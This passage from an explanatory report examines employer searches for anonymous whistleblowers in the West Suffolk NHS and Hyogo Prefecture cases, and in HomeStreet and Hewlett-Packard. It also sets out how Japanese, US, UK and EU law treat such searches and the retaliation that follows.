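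The handwriting inquiry began before there was any shortlist. In January 2019 the director of workforce sent the trust's expert a photograph of the letter's envelope, along with another envelope that she had kept in her office. The second envelope had held a petition that Dr C had started about junior doctors' pay. The only handwriting on that envelope was two words, the director's name.

The director told Outram that she did not know who had written those words and was not accusing Dr C. But when the expert replied that he had too little writing to give more than a limited opinion, she obtained a scan of Dr C's handwriting and nobody else's. A colleague warned that sending a sample from only one person could reflect badly on the trust, and she did not send it. Outram could find no credible explanation for obtaining the sample so early, and thought one possible inference was that the trust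 was unfairly targeting Dr C.

At the end of August, the trust sent samples from five people to the expert. Two of the five were the consultants with alibis, whom it had already released from the investigation. The trust cleared another suspect, whose reason for opening the record was weaker than Dr C's, apparently without ever sending the expert a sample from him.

The expert found "a significant number of similarities" between Dr C's writing and the envelope, though he said the opportunities for comparison were limited. He concluded it was "more likely than not" that she had addressed it. This was the fourth of five levels on his scale, below "conclusive", "very strong" and "strong" evidence. Nobody had told him that the five people came from a list of at least 131.

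### Why the size of the list matters

Handwriting can suggest that one person is more likely than another to be the author. But the chance that this person is the author also depends on how many other people could have written the text, and an expert who sees five samples cannot know that.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of suspects matters. The numbers are illustrative, because the expert did not put a figure on the strength of the match. Suppose that all the suspects are equally likely to be the author at first, and that a match makes one person ten times as likely as each of the others. The matched person then has ten shares of the probability and everyone else has one. With five suspects there are 14 shares, so the matched person's chance of being the author is 10/14, or about 71%. With 131 suspects there are 140 shares, and the chance is 10/140, or about 7%.

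| Equally likely suspects | Chance that the matched person is the author |
|---|---|
| 5 (the samples the expert compared) | 71% |
| 7 (the shortlist) | 63% |
| 131 (the people the trust emailed) | 7% |
| 201 (everyone in the log who saw the address) | 5% |

This is because a larger group contains more innocent people whose writing happens to resemble the author's. A test that always matches the author but also matches one innocent person in ten fits the same assumption. Among 131 people, it would produce about 13 false matches as well as the true one, and the trust never looked for other matches.

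If 131 people were equally likely to be the author, a match would have to make one of them more than 130 times likelier than each of the others before that person was probably the author. Even the 7% is a high estimate, because it assumes that the author was on the list. If there was an even chance that the author was missing from the list because they had used a paper label or the shared login, the figure falls below 4%.

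The 131 were not equally likely to be the author, since an intensive care nurse who had never heard of Dr A's injection could hardly have written about it. Good evidence about who knew would justify a smaller group. But if only 20 of the 131 had known, the chance that the matched person was the author would still be only about 34%, and the trust had no reliable way of narrowing those 20 to five.

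The chief executive and the chief operating officer stressed to Outram that the expert had found Dr C "more likely than not" to be the author. Outram replied that this was weak evidence on the expert's own scale, and that others among the 201 might well have matched if anyone had tested them.

### The accusation against Dr C

On 16 September 2019, the deputy chief operating officer reported that Dr C was the only person for whom there was evidence of having sent the letter. She had opened the record, she knew about the injection, and the expert had found similarities in her handwriting. The first two points applied to many of her colleagues. He had not interviewed her, because she was on sick leave with stress. He later told Outram that he had been careful not to present the evidence as irrefutable.

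Eight days later, the chief operating officer added the letter to a disciplinary case against Dr C. The trust had opened the case in March over claims that she had undermined the medical director and other executives. Some of the allegations concerned her criticism of how they had handled Dr A. Outram traced the case back to a confidential email that Dr C had sent the trust's chair in July 2018 about the injection.

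Dr C denied writing the letter and hired her own handwriting expert, who concluded without qualification that she had not addressed the envelope. The outside investigator in the disciplinary case preferred the trust's expert, pointing out that Dr C had supplied new samples for her expert's test and that the test was not blind. These were reasonable concerns about her expert's conclusion, but they did not strengthen the trust's evidence. The investigator also believed that few people had access to the address, because he did not know the details of the earlier search.

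He also counted Dr C's "unwavering and undeterred pursuit" of the injection issue against her, so the complaints that had helped put her on the shortlist were then used as further evidence that the shortlist was right.

Outram drew the opposite conclusion from them. Dr C had made her complaints under her own name and taken them to the trust's leaders, so an anonymous letter would have been out of character. The log showed no access by Dr C after the patient's death, and she was on sick leave when somebody posted the letter more than six weeks later. Everyone who knew her work described her as an excellent clinician, and she had met the family herself.

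Some of this evidence is weak, because a log that could miss the author could also have missed Dr C. She might also have noted the address earlier, although Outram found that implausible. The timing is more persuasive. On 12 October 2018 Dr C met two non-executive directors, who took her concerns seriously, and by all accounts the discussions went well. The envelope was postmarked 15 October, and she had little reason to go outside the trust so soon after that meeting. Outram did not try to identify the author, which she considered impossible, but wrote that she did not believe it was Dr C.

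The trust suspended the disciplinary case when the government announced the review in January 2020, and dropped the case about 20 months after it began. By then, Dr C had taken about nine months of sick leave for stress. The BBC's *'Witch hunt' Suffolk NHS boss still paid after stepping down* names her as Dr Patricia Mills, who said she had feared losing a 30-year career in a job that she "absolutely loved".

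### What happened to those responsible

The chief executive, Stephen Dunn, announced his departure in July 2021 and stood down in August, four months before the review came out. BBC's *West Suffolk Hospital* quotes him as saying that the previous 18 months had brought "operational, structural and cultural challenges" and that it was time to step back. The trust seconded him to the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and was due to keep employing him until September 2022. The BBC understood that this period included his contractual notice, and reported that his salary and pension benefits for the previous year came to between £270,000 and £275,000.

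The medical director and the chief operating officer had announced earlier in 2021 that they were leaving their posts. They cited personal reasons and retirement, according to the Thetford and Brandon Times (2021), and the medical director stayed on as a part-time consultant. The director of workforce had already retired. The chair, Sheila Childerhouse, resigned in the month the review appeared and accepted "personal accountability" for the failings, the Bury Mercury reported. Of the five, only she publicly linked her departure to the review's findings.

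Dunn had sent written apologies to the people directly involved, but most of the suspects told Outram that these were not enough. In its *Response to independent review findings*, West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust apologised again and acknowledged the "improper pursuit" of a group of staff and a "wrongful disciplinary process" against one clinician. By then it had appointed two new staff to receive concerns and assigned a non-executive director to oversee every formal case about a doctor's conduct or capability. It had also paused its other personnel cases to reconsider them, and resolved about three-quarters without a formal hearing.

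In *West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust*, a statement to Parliament, the health minister, Argar (2021), said that the NHS should concentrate on what somebody is reporting and why, even when the report arrives by an inappropriate route. He also said the review had found fingerprinting and handwriting analysis inappropriate in any NHS setting. Outram had been slightly more cautious, calling their use "extremely ill-judged" in a case where nobody had committed a crime. The minister announced no penalty and no new rule against such searches.

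No fine on the trust, professional sanction against the executives over the search, or compensation for the seven suspects has come to light.

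## What happened when the author was found: Hyogo Prefecture

Officials in Hyogo Prefecture identified the whistleblower in four days in March 2024, whereas West Suffolk's managers searched for nine months and probably accused the wrong person. The prefecture then disciplined him, and a senior official showed politicians private material from the whistleblower's work computer. The whistleblower died that July.

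*文書問題調査特別委員会 調査報告書* (2025), the final report of a prefectural assembly committee with legal powers to summon witnesses, gives the fullest account. It sets out the events day by day and follows about 42 hours of questioning. The committee's members were politicians, and the assembly had passed its vote of no confidence in the governor before they finished, so their judgements call for more caution than the dates they give. However, they did record where the governor's memory differed from that of his officials.

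### The document

On 12 March 2024 the head of the Nishi-Harima regional bureau anonymously sent a document to news organisations, the police and some politicians. It contained seven allegations about Governor Motohiko Saito and the people around him, and the committee later checked each one.

| Allegation | What the assembly committee found |
|---|---|
| The deputy governor's treatment of Makoto Iokibe, a scholar who chaired a research institute linked to the prefecture, hastened his death | The deputy did tell him that two of his colleagues would lose their posts, which angered him; the author conceded that the link with his death was speculation |
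| Officials campaigned illegally for Saito in 2021 and won promotion for it | Not confirmed |
| Saito was already asking business groups for votes at the next election | He visited them to explain the 2024 budget and a review of business advisers; the committee could not confirm that he asked for votes |
| Saito collected gifts | He took most of them home; the committee could not confirm that he had accepted a coffee machine, the best-known example |
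| Officials pressed business groups to buy tickets for his fundraising party | Senior staff of a public loan-guarantee body did ask them to buy tickets; the committee found no threat to cut subsidies |
| The prefecture raised subsidies to local banks, which paid part of the money back as donations for a baseball victory parade | The subsidies and the donations rose at about the same time; the committee could not confirm a link |
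| Saito bullied his staff | Largely true |

Five of the seven allegations therefore had some basis in fact. The author also made mistakes. He dated the deputy governor's visit to the day before Iokibe died, but it took place six days before his death. It was unfair to suggest on such evidence that two men had shortened someone's life, and Saito had reason to be angry.

### Four days in March

Saito received a copy from a private citizen on 20 March. The next day he called in the deputy governor, Yasutaka Katayama, and three other senior officials, and told them to find out who had written it and why. Nobody at the meeting raised the whistleblower law. Katayama later testified that he had not known the law might protect the author, according to Jiji Press' *Hyogo Governor Told Deputy to Identify Whistleblower*.

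The document accused Katayama by name of organising both the ticket sales and the bank donations. One of the document's subjects had therefore put another, Katayama, in charge of finding its author. At Barclays, the chief executive had a conflict of interest, but the security staff he used did not.

On 22 and 23 March, personnel officials obtained a year of the bureau chief's work emails without his consent. The committee accepted that some misconduct inquiries require inspecting work email. But the prefecture had no rules for such inspections and kept no record of how it conducted this one, so nobody could check afterwards whether the officials had stayed within reasonable limits.

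Katayama and the personnel officials questioned the bureau chief and two colleagues on 25 March. Katayama told the bureau chief to unplug a private USB stick from his official computer, then took the computer back to headquarters. Officials also read LINE messages on a colleague's own phone. The colleague had agreed, though it is hard to refuse an employer who suspects you. They turned out to have had no part in the document.

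In the same interview Katayama told the bureau chief that he would have to investigate everyone named in the emails. "Please remember that all suspected officials are still employed," he added. The bureau chief telephoned the personnel officials that day and said he had written the document alone, putting it together from rumours. He asked them not to drag in the people around him.

The committee doubted that this was the whole truth. People named in the document were running the inquiry, and he could not explain where his information came from without exposing his sources. His information about the research institute, at least, was more than rumour. It came from an employee in whom Iokibe had confided, and that employee's testimony largely matched the document.

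### Discipline before the facts

By 27 March the personnel officials had prepared answers for the governor's press conference, saying that he could not discuss details until they had investigated. One of the officials from the first meeting had also suggested an outside inquiry. Instead, Saito announced that he had removed the bureau chief from his post. He called the document a pack of lies and said that its author admitted this, although the author had not. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Hyogo Governor Saito’s Refrain Under Third-Party Review* quotes Saito as saying that writing it in working hours out of dissatisfaction was "unworthy of a public servant".

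Katayama and the personnel officials were surprised, because they thought the investigation was only beginning. The prefecture had also blocked the bureau chief's retirement, which kept him subject to its disciplinary rules. If Saito wanted to protect his reputation, the press conference was a poor way to do it, because few people knew about the document at that point. The committee thought his own remarks caused much of the publicity.

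On 1 April the prefecture's lawyer advised that an internal inquiry would be enough, since an outside one would take time and money. Three days later the author submitted his allegations to the prefecture's own whistleblowing office. The personnel officials testified that they then advised waiting for the result before disciplining him, but that on 15 April Saito asked for the discipline to come sooner because he wanted to change the direction of the wind. They planned it for 24 April, found that unworkable, and after more discussion settled on 7 May. Saito told the committee that he did not remember any advice to wait, and Jiji Press reported that he denied telling anyone to skip procedures.

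On 7 May the prefecture suspended the author for three months. English reports differ on the penalty, and The Japan Times called it a "punitive dismissal", but the committee's report makes clear that it was a suspension. The confusion may come from his removal as bureau chief on 27 March, when he lost that post but remained employed.

### What the prefecture did with the material it found

Officials had opened the author's email and taken his computer to find out whether he wrote the document. After confirming that he had, they still had access to everything else on the computer.

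The committee found that the prefecture had identified misconduct by the author from files on the computer and disciplined him for it. The committee compared this to using illegally obtained evidence in court.

Witnesses also used the files to defend the search. The emails and documents contained words such as "coup" and "overthrow", a proposed list of appointments and material disparaging the governor. The witnesses argued that the author had therefore acted for an improper purpose and the document was never whistleblowing. But Saito ordered the search on 21 March, before anyone had read the files. The committee pointed out that if an employer could justify a search by what it later found, the official guidelines against searches would have no effect. The personnel officials, after consulting the lawyer, said they had never concluded that his purpose was improper.

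The material then left the personnel department. In April 2024, while the author's report to the whistleblowing office was pending, the head of the general affairs department, Chiaki Inomoto, showed three assembly members printouts of the author's private information and explained the contents. Inomoto was also the official responsible for protecting personal information across the prefecture. The committee later asked for a register of how officials had stored the material and who had taken it out, but the prefecture had none.

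Inomoto refused to testify about the leak. Others told the committee in interviews that Inomoto had disparaged the document, and the committee saw signs of an attempt to destroy the document's credibility by degrading its author. Assembly members were an obvious audience for this because they could decide to investigate the allegations, as they did in June.

On 2 July the author's lawyer asked the committee to respect the author's rights when handling the private material. The author died that month. On 16 July the committee's leaders decided not to use the material because they considered his private life irrelevant to whether the allegations were true. Katayama nevertheless began to describe it at a closed hearing in October, and the chairman stopped him.

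The committee's report mentions the death without discussing its cause. Some people blame the leak, but none of the published findings described here establishes that the leak caused it.

The exposure became much wider during the election for governor in November 2024, four months after the author's death. Takashi Tachibana, the leader of a small party, entered the race to help Saito and circulated private information about the author, according to FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Governor Saito Under Fire, Refuses Criminal Action in Info Leak Scandal*. The magazine believes that Tachibana's campaign helped Saito win. 大友, who is critical of the case against Saito, also notes that observers had expected Saito to struggle before details of the author's conduct appeared online. Neither source measures the effect on votes.

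### What the inquiries concluded

The assembly adopted its committee's report by majority vote on 5 March 2025 (The Japan Times, 2025). The committee thought it highly likely that the document qualified as whistleblowing to outsiders and that the prefecture had broken the law. It relied partly on the parade allegation, which described a possible crime. Police had accepted a criminal complaint about it.

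Two weeks later a panel of lawyers reached a firmer conclusion. The prefecture had set up the panel, but its founding rules had the Hyogo bar association choose the three members and allowed each member one assistant, also a lawyer. The panel found that the search violated the whistleblower law and that Saito's part in it was "extremely inappropriate", according to Jiji Press' *3rd-Party Panel Criticizes Hyogo Govt for Identifying Whistleblower*. It also found the discipline invalid. These conclusions are harder to dismiss as politics because the panel's members did not sit in the assembly.

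Reports disagree about how many cases of harassment the panel upheld. Jiji Press reported that the panel upheld six of the ten cases it examined, while The Japan Times said a week later that it had identified ten. Both reports support a figure of at least six, and one of them has probably confused the cases examined with the cases upheld, since the number ten appears in both.

The assembly committee gave examples of Saito's behaviour. He had banged a desk, thrown a sticky note towards a screen in front of Katayama, and shouted at an official because barriers had forced him to leave his car 20 metres from a building. Of his 4,885 chat messages with senior staff in one year, 44% were sent at night or on days off. No witness said outright that they had suffered "power harassment", the Japanese term for bullying by a superior, but the committee thought the term was no exaggeration. Of the 6,725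 prefectural staff who answered its survey, 140 said they had seen or experienced such behaviour, and another 800 said they had heard of it from someone who had.

Not every expert agreed about the search, and one suggested to the committee that the law might exceptionally have allowed it in this case. Shuya Nomura, a lawyer and law professor, urged the committee to separate what was unlawful from what was merely unwise, and not to judge with hindsight. That advice is sound where officials had a real choice between reasonable methods. But Saito and Katayama could have seen the conflict of interest at the time, on 21 March, because they had the document in front of them and it accused them both.

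### Saito's defence

Saito has apologised to his staff but has not accepted that the search was wrong. When the assembly adopted its report, he called his own and the prefecture's responses "appropriate and legal". He repeated this after the lawyers' findings, said he doubted that the document was whistleblowing, and refused to revoke the author's punishment.

His main argument is that the document merely collected rumours, so its author lacked adequate grounds for believing it. The committee replied that such grounds affect the protection a whistleblower receives, not whether a report counts as whistleblowing. He also relies on the author's use of the word "rumours", which came on the day Katayama told the author that colleagues whose names came up would be investigated. Yamaguchi, a lawyer who sits on a government panel on the whistleblower law, told the committee that employers do not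 normally check whether a report is true before protecting its author.

Saito also calls the document "highly libelous", and parts of it made serious accusations that nobody has confirmed. This was a good reason to have the claims checked quickly by someone other than a person he had picked from among the accused, but checking them did not require him to know who wrote them.

The Consumer Affairs Agency, which oversees the whistleblower law, emailed to point out that his position differed from the government's official interpretation. FRIDAY DIGITAL reports that he took the email as "general legal advice".

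### What happened to the people involved

Katayama resigned as deputy governor in late July 2024. Saito lost office after the unanimous no-confidence vote of 19 September. He ran again and won two months later with 1.1 million votes.

In May 2025 another panel reported on how the private information had been leaked to assembly members. According to The Japan Times, it concluded that Inomoto had very probably acted on instructions from Saito and Katayama. Saito said that he thought someone had told him about the information, but that he had given no instructions and Inomoto had shared it on his own initiative. The prefecture suspended Inomoto for three months, the same penalty it had given the author a year earlier. It took more than a year to punish Inomoto for the leak, compared with less than two months to punish the author for the document.

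Saito proposed to cut his own pay by 50% for three months, up from an existing cut of 30%. The assembly held the measure over for further study at its June session, according to its newsletter.

The prefecture was also selective about filing criminal complaints. Three parties in the assembly asked Saito to file one against Inomoto, and he refused. But in May 2025 the prefecture had filed one against persons unknown over other information that had appeared online and in the press. Police eventually identified an ordinary employee as the suspect in that case. On 27 March 2026 prosecutors declined to charge the employee. The prefecture told the assembly that prosecutors lacked evidence that the employee had learned the information through work.

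The same day, prosecutors decided not to indict Saito, Katayama or Inomoto over the leak to the assembly members. Hiroshi Kamiwaki, a professor at Kobe Gakuin University, had filed the complaint that the prefecture would not file. Jiji Press' *Hyogo Governor Not Indicted over Info Leak Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited insufficient suspicion for Saito and Katayama but suspended prosecution for Inomoto. In Japan, suspending prosecution usually means that prosecutors think they could prove the offence but choose not to charge it. The decision on Saito does not contradict the panel, since prosecutors need much stronger evidence than an inquiry that reports what was very probable.

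Kamiwaki said he would consider asking a prosecution inquest panel, a group of citizens who review such decisions, to look at the case. No panel ruling on the leak is known. In June 2026, a Kobe inquest panel upheld a decision not to indict Saito, but that case concerned a payment of 715,000 yen to a public relations firm during his election campaign, according to Jiji Press' *Panel Upholds Decision Not to Indict Hyogo Governor*.

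Since 1 December 2026, when the amended Whistleblower Protection Act took effect, anyone who dismisses or disciplines a public employee for whistleblowing can face up to six months in prison, according to Japanese Law Translation's summary. The Hyogo case predates these new penalties. Saito was still governor in August 2026, when News On Japan's *Hyogo Faces Belt-Tightening After Fiscal Downgrade* reported his comments on the prefecture's debts.

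Besides penalties, the assembly committee had asked for a permanent outside body to check whether whistleblowers suffer retaliation, a rule keeping the subjects of a report out of any inquiry into it, and a public promise never to inspect employees' own phones again. It also reminded the prefecture of its duty to repair the harm done to a whistleblower. Professor Okuyama, who had given evidence to the committee, said in FRIDAY DIGITAL's *PC Leak Controversy* that the prefecture had still not done so.

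Staff and outsiders still report wrongdoing to the prefecture. Its whistleblowing committee counted 34 internal and 28 external reports in the year to March 2026, and the prefecture had taken corrective action on 17 of them by July. It received nine more between April and June. That is a slower rate, but one quarter is too short to show whether people have become more reluctant to report.

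## How to tell whether a search is unlawful

Disagreements like the one over the Hyogo search are hard to settle because few laws mention searches at all. Most rules reach a search only indirectly, through the methods an employer uses, the reports it discourages, or what it does once it has a name. Someone judging a search can work through five questions:

1. Does the law forbid the search itself?
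2. Did the search impede reports to a regulator?
3. Was the method illegal?
4. Did the employer retaliate or disclose the name?
5. Does a conduct rule for the sector apply?

A single "yes" shows that the employer, or someone acting for it, broke a rule. Retaliation and disclosure come late in the list because they usually happen after a search.

### Does the law forbid the search itself?

Article 11-3 of Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act now prohibits employers from trying to identify a whistleblower without "justifiable grounds". The test is the employer's purpose, so an unjustified search breaks the rule even if it finds nobody, but an employer doesn't break it by accidentally learning the name during an honest inquiry.

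An expert committee recommended the ban after meeting in 2024, as the Hyogo case unfolded. According to its report, published by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2025), employers were already supposed to prevent searches under official guidelines, but court cases and other evidence suggested that many had not understood this.

The ban applies to employers of every size, including public bodies, and to companies that use agency workers or freelancers. It also protects people who reported before it took effect, so an employer that starts looking today for the author of a 2024 letter is breaking the law.

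According to the *公益通報ハンドブック*, the ban applies even if the whistleblower does not meet the Act's conditions for protection against retaliation. An employer therefore cannot justify a search by saying that the whistleblower had weak grounds, as Saito did.

The author must still be a whistleblower under the Act, meaning a worker, freelancer, company officer or recent leaver who reports, without a wrongful purpose, a breach of a listed law that can lead to a criminal penalty or civil fine. The list had 509 laws in June 2026. The ban does not cover a search for a customer who complained, or for someone who wrote a letter about bullying that breaks none of the listed laws.

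An employer often cannot tell whether the ban covers an anonymous letter without knowing who wrote it. If it wrongly guesses that the author is an outsider and starts searching, it breaks the law. It is safer to treat any letter that alleges a listed offence as covered, unless something other than the author's name shows that it isn't.

### What counts as "justifiable grounds"

The Act does not define "justifiable grounds" in Article 11-3, and no court has yet interpreted the phrase. According to the handbook, the acceptable grounds are very limited. Its one example is that a designated handler may question an anonymous author when the investigation depends on the answer. The committee gave a similar example and warned that interpreting the phrase broadly would let employers evade the ban.

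In the example, the handler must keep the answer secret, and the author can decline to give one. An employer that checks printer logs or compares handwriting provides neither safeguard. The example also does not support the reasons employers usually give, such as suspicion of malice, a wish to protect the accused, or fear of further letters. A court might accept one of these reasons in an extreme case, but an employer would be unwise to count on it.

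The committee pointed out that someone who knowingly makes a false report may already be guilty of obstructing a business by deception, or of defamation if the report reaches the public. An employer with evidence that a report was knowingly false can go to the police, who have no stake in what the letter alleges.

The ban also allows ordinary investigations. In the committee's view, an employer can interview people, send out questionnaires and collect documents to check the alleged breach, because these steps are not meant to identify anyone. For example, if a letter alleges bribery in a purchasing department, the employer could search the department's email for payments to the supplier involved, even if this happened to reveal the letter's author, but not for phrases that appear in the letter.

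### Why the Japanese ban is hard to enforce

Nobody can go to prison or pay a fine for breaking Article 11-3. The Act lists its offences in Articles 21 to 24, and searching for a whistleblower is not one of them.

Some people the committee consulted wanted a penalty for searches, but the committee decided against one for the time being. It reasoned that a search without retaliation is not antisocial enough to be a crime, and that punishing one would be inconsistent when a manager who leaks a whistleblower's name commits no offence unless they are a designated handler. It also feared that a penalty would make investigators hold back from legitimate inquiries. It compared a search to preparation for retaliation, and noted that Japan punishes preparation alone only in exceptional cases, mostly for grave crimes such as murder, arson and robbery.

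The concern about investigators is the most persuasive of these, since the difference between an inquiry and a search depends on purpose, which is hard to prove. The comparison with preparation is weaker, because the committee had itself said that searches frighten whistleblowers and discourage their colleagues, and both harms occur even if the employer never retaliates.

Designated handlers who reveal a whistleblower's identity without just cause commit a criminal offence, punishable by a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The committee noted that anyone who gets the name out of a handler in order to find the whistleblower may be guilty of instigating that offence. An executive who presses the whistleblowing team for a name therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who hires a handwriting expert.

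The Consumer Affairs Agency has no direct power over searches either. Its powers come from Article 11, which requires employers to appoint handlers and maintain a whistleblowing system. Under that article's guidelines, employers should take steps to prevent searches and discipline staff who carry them out. If an employer with more than 300 workers lacks such measures, the agency can recommend changes and publicly name the employer if it refuses.

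Abe, Johns and Fukazawa (2025), in *Key Upcoming Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe the reform as turning the agency from an advisory body into an enforcement agency. That is true of the duty to appoint handlers, where the agency can now issue orders and an employer that disobeys commits an offence. For searches, its strongest sanction is still publicity. It can use that sanction only when the employer's system is at fault, so it could do little about a chief executive who ignored a good policy unless the company then failed to discipline them.

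Article 20 exempts national and local government from these powers. The ban still applies to prefectures, but the agency cannot formally recommend that they comply. On 2 December 2026, the day after the ban took effect, reporters repeatedly asked Saito whether Hyogo would search for the author if the same document arrived now. J-CAST News (2026), in *告発文書が今届いたら、斎藤元彦知事は通報者を探すのか*, reported that he promised to "respond appropriately" under the law and the prefecture's rules, but would not say whether it would search.

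That leaves the whistleblower to enforce the ban. The handbook says that a whistleblower can respond to a search by suing, seeking mediation or using the government's services for labour disputes. But a whistleblower who is still anonymous would normally have to come forward to do any of these, which would give the employer the name it was looking for. The government must review the amended Act after about three years and could reconsider penalties then.

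### Did the search impede reports to a regulator?

The committee found no ban on searches or penalty for them in the whistleblower laws of the major advanced countries. It found that several of these countries, including the United States, forbid employers from obstructing reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied such a rule to HomeStreet, the bank that searched for a whistleblower in 2015. The facts come from the SEC order that settled the case, *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen* (2017).

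HomeStreet had already heard about the problem from its own staff. It used contracts called swaps to offset changes in the value of some of its loans. It also used an accounting treatment that smoothed its reported income, which was allowed only if the swaps passed a regular test. In October 2014 the treasurer, Darrell van Amen, told a junior employee to adjust the figures so that the swaps passed. The employee and two colleagues refused and went to human resources. They also told an executive, whom the SEC calls Executive A, and together they took the matter to senior management.

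After a board committee investigated, the bank concluded that the adjustments were wrong and disclosed the errors in November 2014. The SEC later counted 64 adjustments since 2011.

After the SEC asked in April 2015 for documents about this accounting, a senior executive asked the only one of the three employees still at the bank whether he had gone to the SEC. The employee said no, and the executive asked if he knew who had. At the employee's exit interview, another executive said he believed he knew who had "done this" to the company. That executive then asked Executive A the same questions, and Executive A also said he was not the whistleblower and did not know who was.

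HomeStreet said it was trying to understand the nature of the SEC's investigation. This is a poor reason, because the SEC's request concerned errors that the bank had investigated and made public five months earlier. If the bank wanted to know more, its lawyers could have asked the SEC.

The bank's next step did more damage to its case. Executive A left in June 2015 and hired a lawyer after the SEC asked him for information. The bank had agreed to advance his legal costs within 20 days of receiving the invoices. On 23 October the bank's lawyer suggested that he might not be entitled to the money if he was a whistleblower, then wrote that there was "no need to debate the meaning" of the relevant terms if Executive A would confirm that he had not prompted the investigation.

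Executive A's lawyer refused, warning that withholding the money from someone who talked to the SEC would almost certainly be illegal. The bank's lawyer asked for confirmation twice more on 27 October, and the bank paid in full the next day. The bank had paid the costs of several other witnesses without asking any of them whether they were the whistleblower, so the question was probably not routine.

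SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. The SEC found that HomeStreet had done so "by taking actions to determine the identity" of the person it suspected, including the suggestion about legal costs. The SEC did not need to show that the bank had silenced anyone, and said it knew of no employee who had failed to come forward.

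It is less clear whether the questions alone would have broken the rule. The word "including" suggests that they also impeded reporting, because it makes the hint about money only one of several acts that did so. When a senior executive asks an employee about contact with the SEC, the employee has an obvious reason to avoid such contact in future. But the SEC did not rule on the questions separately, and the threat to someone's legal costs was a much stronger example. HomeStreet settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, and the order states that they do not bind anyone else. A lawyer could reasonably cite the case as a warning to employers, but not as proof that every search breaks the rule.

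The $500,000 penalty does not settle whether the search was unlawful, because it also covered the accounting violations and severance agreements that made departing employees give up any financial award for reporting to the SEC. The SEC treated those agreements as obstruction in their own right, and it did not say how much of the penalty was for the search. Van Amen paid $20,000 for his part in the accounting violations, and neither of the executives who questioned staff was charged.

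Rule 21F-17 is also limited to communication with the SEC about securities law, so an employer that looks for the author of an internal letter about patient safety does not break it. But if the letter is about a company's accounts, its author may well be thinking of going to the SEC next, and a search could discourage that.

### Was the method illegal?

An employer can have a good reason to search for someone and still break the law by using illegal methods. Hewlett-Packard, the US computer company, did this in 2005 and 2006 when it tried to find out who was leaking boardroom discussions to journalists.

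Patricia Dunn, who chaired Hewlett-Packard's board, began an inquiry into leaks in 2005. It resumed in January 2006 after the news site CNET published details of the company's strategy. Investigators working for the company obtained telephone records by pretending to be the customers, a practice known as pretexting. They targeted directors, journalists, employees and some of their relatives. In May 2006 the board learned that the source was one of its members, George Keyworth. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest at the inquiry, and the methods became public that September.

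The CNET article described business plans, not wrongdoing, so Keyworth was not obviously a whistleblower. Hewlett-Packard had a legitimate interest in keeping its board's discussions confidential, and it found the right person, but neither fact protected it.

In December 2006 the company paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California's attorney general. He had also filed criminal charges against Dunn, a company lawyer who oversaw ethics, and three outside investigators. In March 2007 a judge dismissed the case against Dunn and agreed to drop the charges against three of the others once they completed 96 hours of community service. The fifth defendant, Bryan Wagner, pleaded guilty to federal charges and was sentenced in 2012 to three months in prison.

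Dunn said she had relied on assurances that the methods were legal. She had some reason to believe them, because no federal law then dealt specifically with obtaining telephone records by pretexting, and California's prosecutors relied on broader offences such as fraud and identity theft. But one of the company's security staff had warned in February 2006 that the method was unethical and probably illegal. Congress soon made pretexting for telephone records an explicit federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, in the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006.

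A director who receives the results of a search should therefore ask how the investigators got them and what they told the people who supplied the information, even if the investigators were contractors. No one is known to have been prosecuted over the false description given to the postal inspector in the Barclays case.

Methods that involve no deception can also be illegal. Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires an employer to have a lawful basis for using personal information and to use no more than it needs. It sets stricter conditions for fingerprints and other biometric data when an employer uses them to identify someone. A worker's consent is a weak basis because it is hard to refuse an employer. West Suffolk's managers took advice on fingerprinting, but it did not show that they could lawfully fingerprint the seven suspects.

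### Did the employer retaliate or disclose the name?

Laws are generally much stricter about what an employer does after identifying a whistleblower than about how it searches for one. Japan's new prison term for dismissing or disciplining a whistleblower applies in private companies as well as public bodies. A court can instead fine an individual up to 300,000 yen, and it can fine a company up to 30 million yen. If the dismissal or discipline comes within a year of the report, a civil court will presume that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. This presumption does not apply to public employees.

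The criminal penalty does not cover harassment or unwelcome transfers, because the committee wanted the offence to be clear and feared disrupting the routine transfers common in Japanese companies. An employer that identifies a whistleblower and moves them to a dead-end job therefore breaks the Act but does not commit a crime under it.

Britain's main whistleblowing law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, gives workers the right not to suffer detriment for making a protected disclosure, and makes it automatically unfair to dismiss them for that reason. It does not mention searches for whistleblowers and has no separate rule on keeping their names secret, although exposing someone can itself be a detriment. Workers who act out of malice are still protected, but a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25% if they did not make the disclosure in good faith.

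A search could itself be a detriment, which British courts take to mean anything a reasonable worker might see as a disadvantage. A demand for fingerprints, with a warning that refusal could be incriminating, might well qualify. Showing why the employer did it is harder. The Act protects a worker who has made a protected disclosure, so on its plain wording an innocent suspect who never reported anything has no claim. Dr C at West Suffolk would have had a better argument than most, because she had raised concerns openly and could have said that managers suspected her because of this.

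The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 does more to protect identity, but it does not expressly ban searches either. Member states must forbid retaliation, including threats and attempts, and this protection extends to people who reported anonymously and were later identified. They must also penalise anyone who hinders a report or breaches the duty to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. National law can give whistleblowers more protection than the directive does, so an employer has to check it.

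Two of these provisions could make a search unlawful. The duty of confidentiality covers any information from which someone could work out the whistleblower's identity, and only authorised staff may see such information without the whistleblower's explicit consent. An employer that handed an anonymous letter and its envelope to a security team would arguably breach this duty before the team found anything. A regulator could also argue, as the SEC did against HomeStreet, that a search hinders reporting. Both arguments are plausible, but the directive's text does not settle either.

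According to a committee of Japan's Cabinet Office, an individual who retaliates against a whistleblower can face three years in prison and a €45,000 fine in France, and a company that does so can be fined up to €500,000 in Germany.

### Does a conduct rule for the sector apply?

A regulator may be able to punish a search that breaks no general law. Since September 2016, UK financial rules have required larger banks, investment firms and insurers to have effective arrangements for handling whistleblowers' reports, including anonymous ones. Firms must also take reasonable measures to prevent victimisation. The rules do not expressly ban searches, but a firm that tried to identify the author of an anonymous report would struggle to show that its arrangements were effective.

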